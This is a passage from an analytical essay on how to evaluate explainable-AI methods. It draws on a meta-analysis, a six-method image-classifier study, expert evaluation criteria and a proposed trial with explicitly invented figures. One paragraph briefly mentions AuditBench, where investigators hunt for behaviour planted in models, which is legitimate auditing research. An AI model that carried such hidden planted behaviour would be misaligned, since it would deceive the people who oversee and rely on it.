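Only the interval for attribution excludes zero, but the differences between the types were not significant (p = 0.49). The intervals are wide enough that, by a rough calculation, the true advantage of attribution over counterfactuals could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4.

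This result counts against recommending one type of explanation for everything, but it doesn't refute the shared premise. Suppose attribution improves performance by 0.2 on one kind of task and does nothing on another, while counterfactuals do the reverse. Each type would average 0.1 over the two tasks, so the type would appear not to matter, even though matching it correctly to the task would gain 0.2 every time. The meta-analysis did not test whether the best type changes with the task, so it could not detect this.

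Haag interprets the result along these lines, using cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the mental work a task requires. Haag cites Herm (2023), who found that on medical images, explanations of why the model gave an answer took less effort and led to better performance than explanations of what would change the answer. This is consistent with the theory, but it is one example, and the meta-analysis does not measure cognitive fit.

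Counterfactuals may have been at a particular disadvantage because the meta-analysis measured whether people made the right decision, and counterfactuals are most useful to people who want to change a decision, such as rejected loan applicants. A good selection aid might not have recommended them for these tasks.

The spread of the results gives a rough idea of how much matching explanations to tasks could achieve. The comparison with AI advice alone combines 68 estimates, and chance accounts for about half of the variation between them. Based on the published figures, the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.2 around their average of 0.09. Some combinations of task and explanation could therefore help by 0.3 or more, and others could do harm.

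But much of this spread comes from five unusual estimates. The average barely changed (0.10) when Haag removed them. The standard deviation of the true effects, however, would fall to about 0.1. The explanations in those five cases may have suited their tasks unusually well or badly, or the estimates may be flukes. If they are flukes, even perfectly matching explanations to tasks like these would add little.

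Haag did not test whether the effect depends on the audience, because most of the studies did not report measures such as participants' knowledge of AI. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 65 user studies, recommends that designers aim for responsible use, acceptance and usability with people new to AI, and for task performance and collaboration with data experts. These different goals are not evidence that one group does better with SHAP and the other with counterfactuals.

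Mangold and colleagues found no user studies of the AI experts who design the algorithms, although debugging is one of these experts' main uses for explanations. They also found that studies often don't evaluate the explanation separately from the whole system, so if people like a system with SHAP plots, the reason may be the rest of the interface.

### Six methods on the same task

A direct comparison avoids some of the problems of pooling different experiments. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024), 139 people judged whether an image classifier had been right about each of 24 pictures. They saw the picture, its correct label and one explanation, but not the classifier's answer. The classifier was right half the time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

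Five of the methods produced heatmaps. The sixth gave the classifier's confidence scores for its top three predictions.

| Method | Judgements that were correct | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 69.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.3% | 78.4% | 42.1% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 58.3% | 74.8% | 41.7% |
| SHAP | 55.8% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
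| LIME | 54.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.2% | 56.1% | 50.4% |

All six methods beat guessing, but only confidence scores did so by much, and they were significantly better than every other method. Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP did the most to help people question the classifier, since people using it rejected 78.1% of wrong outputs. But they also rejected 66.5% of correct ones, so SHAP made them suspicious of outputs in general. The 78.1% figure alone doesn't show that SHAP helped people spot errors, because rejecting every output would also catch every error.

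In this experiment, no weighting of wrong acceptances against wrong rejections would justify choosing a heatmap to suit the purpose. Suppose half the outputs are wrong, and accepting a wrong output does *c* times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Using SHAP then leads to less harm than using confidence scores only if *c* is above about 3, but at that level rejecting every output leads to less harm than using either. Grad-CAM beats confidence scores only when *c* is so low that accepting every output would be at least as good.

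Confidence scores had an advantage because a classifier is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. They don't explain why it gave an answer, so they would not help a developer find the cause of a low score. But a person who only has to decide whether to accept the answer may not need an explanation. Confidence scores are not among eXplego's 13 methods, and any aid that begins with a list of explanation methods could easily leave out this simpler option.

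The experiment has clear limits. Labarta and colleagues ran the survey in 2022 with two old image classifiers and recruited mostly through a university. Each person judged only four pictures per method. Participants also didn't see the model's answer, which people usually can in practice, and knowing it might change how they use a heatmap.

More recent comparisons found larger differences between methods when people or agents had to learn about the model itself. In the 2025 study of software agents, the choice of method clearly affected how often users identified an agent's goal. In AuditBench, the investigator succeeded more than twice as often with the best tool as with the worst, and whether a tool helped also depended on the planted behaviour.

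This is the best support for the shared premise, and it may also explain why the Bamberg result is so small. People deciding whether an applicant will repay a loan already get most of the model's information from the AI's advice, while people trying to learn how the model works may have only the explanation. Haag excluded studies in which people had to predict the model's output, to keep the rest comparable, so the meta-analysis leaves out some of the tasks where the choice of method may matter most.

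### What experts would measure

A fair comparison of methods also depends on measuring the right result. In spring 2025, 20 researchers met at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to work on reusable experiments for explanation methods. They included Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, who proposed the fact sheets in 2019. One participant had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explanations.

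The seminar report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly in *Explainability in Focus* links a much shorter list of criteria to what people want to do. The entry for decision support comes from one of the report's worked cases.

| Purpose | Most relevant | Less relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Performance of the improved model, faithfulness, stability, understanding, actionability | End users' satisfaction |
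| Assessing its capabilities (auditing) | Actual understanding, faithfulness, stability, coverage of many cases, self-reported trust | Performance and reliance |
| Supporting a decision | Correct decisions, appropriate reliance | Understanding of the model (optional) |

The entry for auditing is debatable. An auditor who finds a serious fault should trust the model less, so a high trust rating would be a poor sign. Auditing games measure performance, which seems a better test than asking auditors whether they understand the model.

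In the decision-support case, a nurse has to choose which of ten patients gets the one free bed in an intensive care unit. The nurse first chooses alone and then sees an AI's ranking of the patients by urgency. Nurses are randomly assigned to three groups. One sees only the ranking, another also sees a counterfactual (what would make patient B more urgent than patient A), and the third also sees attribution scores for why the AI ranked A above B.

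The AI is right in 80% of the cases. The researchers record whether the nurse picks the right patient, separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Following correct advice counts as appropriate reliance, ignoring correct advice as underreliance, and following wrong advice as overreliance. An explanation that only made nurses more likely to follow the AI would therefore reduce underreliance and increase overreliance, much as the heatmaps did for Labarta and colleagues.

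The 80% figure is realistic, but a nurse who makes 20 decisions sees only four AI errors, so the study would need many nurses to measure overreliance well.

Stumpf and colleagues present this experiment as a template and don't report running it. They also don't predict whether counterfactuals or attribution scores would perform better. Researchers can use the criteria to judge the two methods for this purpose, but they would have to run the experiment to find out which one is better.

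### A trial with known answers

The same approach could test a selection aid. The home-equity model from IBM's tutorial would be a good subject because researchers could give each of its three audiences a task with a checkable answer. For the developer, they could plant a fault in the model and see whether the developer finds it. For the loan officer, they could use past loans whose outcomes they know. For the applicant, they could set limits on what a person could realistically change, then run the applicant's proposed changes through the model to see whether it approves the loan.

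The researchers would begin by measuring how well each method works for each task, with people randomly assigned to the methods. They should include the model's prediction without an explanation, because an explanation that adds nothing to it isn't worth choosing. The results might look like this, with made-up figures:

| Method | Developer finds the fault | Officer decides correctly | Applicant finds a change that works | Average |
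|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 10% | 65% | 10% | 28% |
| Confidence score | 10% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Similar past cases | 30% | 66% | 20% | 39% |
| Feature attribution | 50% | 66% | 30% | 49% |
| Counterfactual | 20% | 64% | 80% | 55% |
| Best method for each task | 50% | 70% | 80% | 67% |

This stage alone would test the premise that the aids share. Here, perfect matching beats the best single method by 12 points, which is the most that any aid could add to a well-chosen default. If the gap were only two points, the researchers could stop, because no aid would be worth the trouble. (Picking the winners and scoring them on the same participants would exaggerate the gap, so the researchers should pick them with half the data and score them with the other half.)

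The next stage would test the aid. Each developer would receive one of the three cases, with a description of the model, the audience and the question. Half, chosen at random, would use the aid, and the other half would choose a method without it, with the same time and access to documentation. Each choice would get its score from the first-stage results. A developer who picked attribution for the applicant would score 30, and one who picked a counterfactual would score 80. These scores come from what people achieved with each method, so they don't depend on the aid's criteria.

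This would be a practical way to produce choice evidence. The researchers would need about 97 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in suitable choices from 40% to 60% at a 5% significance level. Comparing the choices of developers who had the same case would also provide consistency evidence without collecting more data.

To get evidence on outcomes, the developers would build the explanations they had chosen, and new users would try the tasks with them. This stage is necessary because a developer can choose a good method but present it badly, and because accurate evidence can fail to help the person or agent who receives it, a problem called the tool-to-agent gap. A third group of users would get a sensible default, which could be the best single method from the first stage or SHAP, since many practitioners would use SHAP anyway.

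The final stage could require a very large number of users. Detecting an effect of 0.09, the average benefit of explanations in the Bamberg meta-analysis, would take about 1,900 users in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 390 in each. Both numbers would be higher in practice because users who receive the same developer's explanation are not fully independent. Finding faults would be a better first task than loan decisions because the methods probably differ more in how well they help users find faults.

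Someone other than the aid's developers should run the trial and publish the analysis plan beforehand. Haag found too little information about how people were assigned to groups in many of the 33 experiments, and the analysis plan was often missing too.

Comparing the aid with the default matters as much for interpreting the result as comparing it with free choice. If developers did better with the aid than without it, its makers could fairly say that it improves choices. But if the default did just as well as the aid, a bank would be better off adopting the default and skipping the questionnaire.
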